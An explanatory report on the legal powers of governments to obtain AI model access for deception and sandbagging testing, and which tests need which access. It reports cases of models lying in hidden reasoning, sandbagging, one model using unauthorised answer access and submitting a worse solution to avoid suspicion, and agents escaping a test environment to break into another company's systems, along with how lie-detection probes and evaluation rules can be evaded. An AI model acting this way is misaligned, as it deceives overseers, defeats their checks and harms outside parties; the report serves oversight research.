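# Legal powers of governments to obtain AI model access for deception and honesty testing

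## What deception testing is and the three ways a government can reach a model

Deception testing is the part of AI safety evaluation that checks whether a model causes or maintains false beliefs in others when it has information showing that those beliefs are false. The people deceived may be the model's users, the company that built it, or the evaluators running the test. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed the ability to deceive human operators among the things the institute would evaluate.

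A small number of companies develop the most advanced models, and most keep them on servers they control. Anyone can question the public product, but many deception tests need further access, which a government has to get from the developer. The law is new and varies by jurisdiction. The European Union can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Britain and the United States test models by agreement with developers. California requires developers to report certain information but not to give anyone access to the model.

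### Deception, honesty and accuracy

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model whether the software it just wrote passed all 40 of its tests, when three failed. A model that overlooked the last page of results, concluded in its reasoning (the working text that many models produce before an answer) that all 40 passed, and reported that is simply wrong. A model that answers "yes", and then "three failed" when the programmer rewords the question, is inconsistent. A third model records the three failures in its reasoning but answers that all 40 passed, and it is the only one of the three that has deceived the programmer. A programmer who sees one answer and no reasoning cannot tell these cases apart.

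A model is honest when its statements match its beliefs, which is separate from whether those beliefs are factually accurate. To test honesty separately, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, took about 1,500 factual propositions with known answers and wrote a prompt for each in which telling the truth would interfere with the task. They then asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. A statement under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answers. If the neutral answers disagreed with one another, they recorded that the model had no belief and did not count a lie.

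Among the ten models with listed rates, lying ran from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern across models has held up better. In a set of 27, models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less honest (−0.60). An official who took rising scores on factual quizzes as a sign of growing honesty would have had the trend backwards for those models. The scoring is somewhat rough, since another AI model sorted the answers and matched human labels in 86.4% of a checked sample.

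Evasion does not count as a lie in this scheme, so a model that dodged every question would be rated perfectly honest. *Truthful AI* (2021) had already pointed out that a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements is trivially honest. Ren and colleagues also left out cases where a model misleads by withholding something. A full deception test has to include them, because saying nothing can leave a person's false belief uncorrected.

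*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines deception more narrowly, as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. The goal is probably the hardest part to establish. Evaluators can often show that a model had certain information and that its answer would lead a reader to believe the opposite, without being able to show what goal the answer served.

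Testing for deception depends on knowing what the model takes to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, can sometimes show this. Where researchers lack that insight, it describes honesty as "operationally undefined". *The MASK Benchmark* avoids the need to examine the model's internal workings by repeatedly asking it neutral questions, but this works only if the model answers them honestly.

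### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, if a good result would count against it. A developer may retrain or withhold a model that appears too dangerous, and *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats understating a dangerous ability to avoid that outcome as a form of strategic deception. Sandbagging is hard to detect from a low score alone, because a model that lacks the ability would get the same score.

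Researchers can make models sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes work from 2024 in which prompts made language models underperform specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities. In other experiments that year, researchers trained "password-locked" models that hid a chosen ability. Because researchers caused the underperformance, these experiments show that sandbagging is possible but are weak evidence of how often models do it unasked.

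Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may behave differently with customers. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could so go undetected before release. Small details can reveal that a prompt is a test, so Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe".

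### Why the public product and the developer's report are not enough

A ministry could test a model through an ordinary subscription. That is the right test for some purposes, since citizens use the public version, but it is limited as a test for deception. Developers train public versions to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. If such a model refuses a question about pathogens, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have answered. Evaluators therefore often want a reduced-safeguard version, in which the developer has weakened or removed the refusals or filters.

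Public products may also hide some or all of the model's reasoning, which held the only evidence of deception in the programmer's case. Testers can use a public product only after its release, when it is too late for a bad finding to prevent the harm. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The developer's own report has a different weakness, since the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Developers usually have better access to their models than any outsider, and their published results are often informative. But in 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and that no outside party could verify the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in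 key areas of the industry and recommended "trust but verify". In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the British framework.

Unlike most products, a model can mislead its own developer, who may then report inaccurate results in good faith.

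### What access means

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned during training, along with the code that runs them. While processing an input, the model computes intermediate numbers called activations. Most outsiders don't see the weights or the activations. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which sends inputs to the developer's servers and returns the outputs.

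Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, usually through an API, without seeing its internals. White-box access means being able to read or alter those internals, such as weights and activations. An evaluator with white-box access could, for example, search the activations for signs that the model represents a statement as false while asserting it.

Black-box access can go well beyond what the public gets. An evaluator who receives a version with reduced safeguards a month before release, along with its full reasoning text, still has black-box access but can learn things that no subscriber could. A power to see source code does not by itself amount to white-box access, because source code is the program that runs the weights and cannot reproduce the model's behaviour without them. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets out how the European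 Commission may obtain access, now lists model weights, source code and APIs separately.

### Compulsion, agreement and disclosure

Compulsion means that a statute backs a demand for access with a penalty. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model. If the developer fails to give access, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a power applies even to developers that don't want to give access, but the statute limits who may request it and on what grounds, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

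Under an agreement, the developer consents to testing and may withdraw. This is legally the weaker instrument, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which works this way, reports that it has access to leading models before their deployment. The Commons committee worries that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to the next model.

Disclosure obliges the developer to give the government information, but not access to the model. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers, among other things, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act is also a form of disclosure, although the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one. Penalties can therefore enforce both disclosure and compulsion, but compulsion gives the government a model to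 test, while disclosure gives it documents and answers that are limited by what the developer itself knows about the model.

One authority may use several of these instruments in turn. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, could only engage informally with developers until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. Its first formal step was to seek disclosure by sending developers requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

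### Regulators and testing institutes

What happens after a test depends largely on who ran it. A regulator such as the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can fine a developer and in extreme cases have a model withdrawn from the European market. A testing institute, such as AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test, advise and, where its terms allow, publish. CAISI sits in the Commerce Department and tests models by agreement with developers. If either institute caught a model deceiving its evaluators, it could tell the developer and its own government, but it could not order a fix or fine anyone.

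The UK government's 2023 paper stated that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. Three years later, the Commons committee noted that, as a result, nothing guarantees action when the institute's assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

Different institutions hold the legal power and the testing skill. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office has a unit for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models, whose providers have extra duties. Christoph, writing in May 2026, described that unit as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer.

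The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has called for Britain to combine legal power and technical skill in a dedicated regulator that could compel model access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In October 2026 the British government proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), who is critical of the amendment, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing. He said rules made by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

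### Main instruments, 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: The UK government presents its AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force, by the European Commission's account.
- August 2024: CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
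- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
- 20 July 2026: The Commission adopts Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 on access to models.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers begin, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.
- 10 August 2026: The implementing regulation enters into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.
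- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first requests for information.
- 19 October 2026: The UK government tables its cyber bill amendment, the date given in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.
- 18 November 2026: The Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in UK law.
- December 2026: The UK business secretary rejects mandatory independent testing.

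## Matching each deception test to the access it requires

In January 2024, outside testers of the leading models could usually only query them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was too little. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box testing can prove that a fault exists but not that a model is free of it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, testers can search for failures more efficiently, examine how a model represents a concept, or train it further to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

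Casper and colleagues drew mostly on general research into attacking, interpreting and retraining models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues provided a direct comparison. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, trained it again to conceal that objective, and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not. That fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team was limited to an API, so the difference may have come from the people rather than their access. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

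The levels below run roughly from shallowest to deepest, though researchers label them differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on the tester's own data at an intermediate "grey-box" level. It lists training checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) under black-box access, since a tester can query one without seeing inside it. A government that asks only for "white-box access" may therefore not get the access it intended, and would do better to name the operations it wants to perform.

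### The public API

With ordinary access, a tester can check whether a model contradicts itself under pressure, as *The MASK Benchmark* does.

A tester can also look for concealed behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. To test this, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, and trained them further not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. Using ordinary chat alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs, and it did best with behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery. Its success rate rose to 58% when a second AI model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. This method doesn't require access to the target's internals, but it does require an API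 that allows plain-text continuation, which a chat window doesn't.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. But Charnock and colleagues point out that query limits on the public product may leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result. A tester who sees only answers also cannot distinguish a model that tells the same lie every time from one that is mistaken.

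### Raw reasoning and answer probabilities

If the developer also supplies the model's full reasoning text, a tester can compare that reasoning with the model's answers. The tester asks questions the model has some reason to answer falsely, mixed with similar questions it should answer honestly. A judge, usually another AI model, reads the reasoning and the answer and decides whether the model knew its answer was false.

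For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving at AISI trained 13 models on which to test lie detectors. One had learned to believe that its user was female, and it used feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French. When the user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny knowing, then told the user it didn't know. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5, and three detectors that did not read the reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the judge, because they selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning.

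A more natural case involves Claude Mythos, a leading model from Anthropic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card, the report that accompanied the model. Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A tester who saw only the score would have recorded an imperfect attempt.

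Models don't always write down what they are acting on. In tests by Højmark and colleagues on versions of OpenAI's o3, the models discussed the automated grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes that models are also becoming more capable without written reasoning.

An API can also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible word. To test self-report, the tester follows the model's answer with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probability of "No" with that of "Yes". A model may always reply "Yes" and still give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this on eight models that had hidden goals and denied them, and the median AUROC was 0.913. AUROC is the chance that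 a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An older log-probability method, which uses unrelated follow-up questions, fell to about chance on Cooney and colleagues' models, so how testers use the probabilities seems to matter as much as having them.

### A reduced-safeguard version

To see whether refusals are hiding a dangerous ability, testers put the same questions to the public version of a model and to a version with reduced safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe one such version, the "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the reduced-safeguard version scores much higher, the safeguards were hiding the ability.

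This comparison prepares for a sandbagging test but does not replace one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that training a model not to refuse may address only open refusals and produce hidden underperformance instead. When AISI's researchers applied such training to models they knew were sandbagging, the models' scores did not improve. A developer that provides a version with reduced safeguards has therefore not shown everything the model can do.

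### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuning test can reveal a hidden ability because a model that already has the ability should need very little training to show it. Testers score the model, train it on one or a few correct solutions, and score it again. A large jump in score after a single example suggests that the model already had the ability.

AISI tried this in a contest with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Cedar imitated the answers of a much smaller model on many kinds of test, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

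In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weak model because the red team had trained it on a weak model's answers.

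In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution raised its scores across several tests, and the blue team caught it. The final tally was still only two of five. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. Later analysis found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning also improved honest models, and the team kept suspecting one of them because it had gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

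Fine-tuning was therefore better at recovering a hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. Recovery may be enough for a government worried about misuse, but a finding about honesty also requires evidence that the model hid the ability. The red team had trained its models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cautions that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from such models than from one that underperforms without being deliberately trained to.

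### Activations and weights

Researchers usually look for deception in activations with a probe, a small classifier that reads another model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w and b are learned parameters, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. To build a probe, researchers have the model make honest and dishonest statements, record the activations, and fit w and b to tell the two groups apart. They then set a threshold that very few honest statements score above and run the probe on new conversations.

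In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that such a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found an error in the code that set the threshold, and corrected the detection rate to 73.2%. When lies are rare, a probe with those error rates can raise more false alarms than it catches lies. Among 1,000 honest answers and 10 lies, it would catch about seven lies and wrongly flag about ten honest answers.

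Probes also tend to do worse on lies unlike those in their training. On the 13 AISI models, which had learned to lie through training, an existing probe did little better than chance, and a new one by Cooney and colleagues reached 0.65. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four open-weight models instructed to lie. With full access to the activations and the most data, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds.

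To address this problem, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts covering 28 kinds of material, and their results are much stronger. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so no reader could have told which model was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is about the clearest example of what a tester would miss without access to activations or log-probabilities.

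The probe in the same work also failed in ways that matter to a government. Its AUROC was only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model didn't believe it was underperforming in that context, and the figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Another model had learned to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider. The probe caught nearly all of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to users of the free version, for whom the model had learned to behave normally. A probe result that shows no deception in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

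Probes also cover less than a full deception test. Hollinsworth and colleagues set out to detect statements that the model believes are false, which leaves out true statements that mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and notes that some probes called deception probes are in effect trained as lie detectors.

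If testers can alter activations as well as read them, they can try steering. They record the activations for honest and dishonest responses, take the average difference between the two, add it to the model's activations while it answers a question, and see whether the answer changes. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, steering towards honesty lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

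*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a more promising use. Its method finds the few internal circuits responsible for sandbagging and resets them to match those of an honest reference model. The method recovered hidden abilities about as well as fine-tuning, without retraining the model. Finding an honest reference for a new commercial model is still an open problem.

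None of this necessarily requires a copy of the weights. In Goyal and colleagues' study, nearly all the benefit of access to the model's internals came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could return that final layer's activations through an API and keep the weights on its own servers.

### Training checkpoints and data

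A finished model may behave honestly because it has learned to be honest or because it has learned that honesty scores well, and either kind of model would pass the same tests. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

They first described two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped. An AI model expanded each description into a large collection of invented memos, articles and papers, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each collection. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The measure is the difference between two rates:

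broken promises when the grader rewards completion − broken promises when the grader rewards honesty

A model that responded only to what the leadership wanted would not break more promises in the first world, where the leadership wants honesty. A late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time in the first world and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 points. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points, so the model had become more sensitive to its grader as training went on.

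Højmark and colleagues chose not to describe the grader in the prompt, which would have needed no fine-tuning, because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test. They also checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party correctly. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. An outsider could not have obtained these figures without OpenAI's help. A tester with the finished model and permission to fine-tune it could have measured the gap in that model, but not how the gap grew during training.

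Training data can reveal where a deceptive habit came from. A tester might search the data for examples that rewarded false answers and then check whether the model behaves as those examples would teach it to. Casper and colleagues make the general point that auditors with access to data can trace a problem to its source. For deception, the main experimental support is the success of the teams with greater access in Marks and colleagues' contest.

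### Internal usage logs

Logs record what the model did in real work, including work for the developer's own staff before release. Tests at every other level of access use arranged situations, and the model may notice. A tester with logs would pick out sessions in which the model reported on its own progress, compare each report with the recorded commands and results, and read any reasoning for signs that the model knew the report was false. Without logs, an outsider depends on the developer's account of what happened.

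That account can change. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes how Anthropic changed its explanation of incidents in which its models affected outside parties during testing. In July 2026 the company attributed them more to faults in the test set-up and operations than to the models' alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. An outside investigator with the full records could have weighed both explanations from the start.

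Outsiders have had little chance to do so. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The case for access to logs rests on such incidents. Goyal and colleagues say their method could measure the value of deployment logs, among other resources, but has not yet done so.

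### Tests and minimum access

| What the test asks | Minimum access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model contradict its neutral answers when under pressure? | Public API | Misses a lie told consistently |
| Does its reasoning contradict its answer? | API with raw reasoning text | The reasoning may leave out the motive |
| Does it lean towards admitting a lie when asked? | API with log-probabilities | Results differ between methods |
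| Is a low score on a dangerous task due to safeguards? | Reduced-safeguard version | Leaves sandbagging undetected |
| Does a hidden ability appear after a little training? | Fine-tuning | Honest models can improve too |
| Does the model represent its own statement as false? | Activations, to read | Often weak on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| Does the answer change when testers alter the model's internal state? | Activations, to read and alter | Can produce false confessions |
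| Did training make honesty depend on reward? | Checkpoints and fine-tuning | Needs close help from the developer |
| Did the model mislead people in real work? | Internal usage logs | Evidence from incidents, not experiments |

### How much depth is worth asking for

Sheshadri and colleagues supply the best evidence against asking for more access. They gave their AI investigator 13 different sets of tools, and the three most successful were all black-box methods. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on hidden goals, the log-probability method did about as well as the best probe (a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908) without using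 the activations that the probe read.

Some of the difficulty in *AuditBench* came from the investigator, which often ignored useful tools or followed false leads from them. A more skilled investigator might have learned more from the same access. The investigator also had no tools for fine-tuning, which helped AISI's blue team catch Cedar, and no access to the training data, which a successful team in Marks and colleagues' contest had. The results are therefore evidence against relying on interpretability tools to find an unknown behaviour, but they don't weaken the case for fine-tuning.

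Deeper access also creates security risks and more work for developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) might let someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A version with reduced safeguards could directly help an attacker who stole it. Developers also have to assign staff to supervise the work and may have to delay a release. Even so, Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that developers can manage the risk. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an API that never releases the weights, or hosting the auditors in a secure room, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Building an API flexible and secure enough for this was still an open research problem when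 they wrote.

Developers currently decide how much access testers get, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access beyond the API as highly limited in practice. Testing time is also short. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues, and a week is hardly enough time to build and check a probe.

The evidence favours starting with good black-box testing that includes the model's raw reasoning, because it takes few resources and finds a good deal. It is not enough when an honest model and a lying model would produce the same text, or when a capable model imitates a weak one. Testers then need access to log-probabilities, activations or fine-tuning, all of which a developer can provide without handing over the weights.

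### A worked example: deliberate failure on a hacking test

Suppose a government institute gives a new model a set of hacking challenges, and the model solves far fewer than its general programming skill would suggest. To find out whether it is underperforming deliberately, the institute would need:

1. **The release version through an API**, unchanged for the length of the test and with enough queries to repeat every challenge several times. Otherwise a low score might be chance.
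2. **The raw reasoning text** from those runs. A plan to fail may appear there, as it did with Claude Mythos. Its absence would prove little.
3. **A reduced-safeguard version of the same model**, to rule out refusals and filters as the cause.
4. **Permission to fine-tune that version** on one correct solution and run the challenges again. The institute should do the same with a model of similar ability that it trusts, since honest models improve too. The size of the jump needs care as well. The same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, although Oak was hiding only about 13.
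5. **Permission to fine-tune a second copy on invented documents**, to learn whether the purpose of the test matters to the model. *Propensities Please* (2026) sets out a method. Researchers take a harmless test, lead the model to believe that it measures a dangerous ability, and see whether the model now fails questions that it had answered correctly before. In that experiment the model's instructions told it to underperform on dangerous tests. An institute would leave those instructions out to see what the model does by itself.
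6. **Activations from at least one layer**, for a probe. The institute should first tell the model to fail on purpose and confirm that the probe's score rises. AISI's blue team discarded its probe for Oak after this check failed.
7. **Several weeks.** AISI's blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still did not get to the one training run that would probably have exposed Oak.

Checkpoints and training data would help explain how the habit arose, but the institute could do without them. Logs matter little for a model that nobody has used yet. The institute most needs fine-tuning access. If the developer refuses it, the institute would have roughly the methods that AISI's blue team had in its first phase, when it classified one model in five correctly.

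## Establishing legal grounds for an evaluation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Office can compel access to a model, whereas a developer can usually refuse fine-tuning access to a government institute in Britain or the United States without breaking the law. But the AI Office first needs a legal ground for evaluating the model, and no article of the AI Act makes a model's dishonesty a ground in itself. The Office has to tie the deception either to a duty that the provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) may have breached or to a risk large enough to count as systemic.

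### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. It applies to any provider that puts such a model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. Article 53 requires all of these providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and nearly all of them to keep technical documentation, but none of these duties concerns honesty.

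The duties that matter for deception apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common approximation for language models is:

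training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word-pieces in the training text

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, and may argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also give this classification to a model trained with less computing power.

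The threshold may soon cover far more models than its drafters expected. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety wrote that they had expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have the extra duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Computing power is also a crude filter for deception testing, because a model just below the threshold can lie as readily as one just above it. Unless the Commission designates the model below the threshold, its provider has no duty to look for systemic risks.

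### Deception in Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The article does not mention deception, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the large-scale harms that these providers must address, and deception can contribute to either.

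The Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) in July 2025 to help providers comply with the Act. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must analyse for every model in the category. One is loss of control, described as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the Code lists deception among its possible sources. Another is harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", which includes attempts to sway either a mass audience or a few people with important decisions to make. The Code lists deception as one means of doing this. The other two are cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

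The Code also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its list of capabilities that may give rise to systemic risk includes those "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", as well as the abilities to evade human oversight and to recognize when an evaluation is under way. It defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours", and lists among them "misalignment with human intent" and a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g. to manipulate or deceive)". A model that writes a convincing con artist in a novel has the capability to deceive but may not have the propensity. Most of the tests in the previous section were meant to measure the propensity. Signatories must consider these capabilities and propensities when they identify risks, but the Code does not forbid a model to have any of them.

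The Code's most direct wording on deception requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Independent outside evaluators should normally get the same conditions, and signatories may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

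These provisions could miss deception in two ways. First, signatories are allowed to run lighter evaluations during development, and these need not meet the standard on sandbagging, which applies to the full assessment before release. Second, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has passed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, which a model could easily meet by sandbagging. The Code of Practice adds some protection by also requiring that the provider know of no differences between the models that could materially raise the risk, but a provider deceived by the model would not know of such differences.

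### Providers that did not sign the Code

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but Article 55 binds all providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whether or not they sign. Providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

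Signing the Code of Practice mostly affects how much a provider has to explain. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise signatories increased trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, and Meta was the most prominent company that had not.

A company that has not signed the Code has not explicitly promised to minimise sandbagging, but it still has to evaluate its models by state-of-the-art methods. The AI Office could reasonably ask why it left out a method that its competitors have accepted as necessary. If the company cannot explain its alternative, the AI Office will find it easier to argue that the information is insufficient, which is one of the two grounds for an evaluation.

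### From a request for information to an evaluation

Until August 2026, the EU depended on AI companies to offer access to their models. Anthropic, for example, offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe journalist Pisonero Hernández. The AI Office can now take formal steps to obtain access, though not all of them are compulsory.

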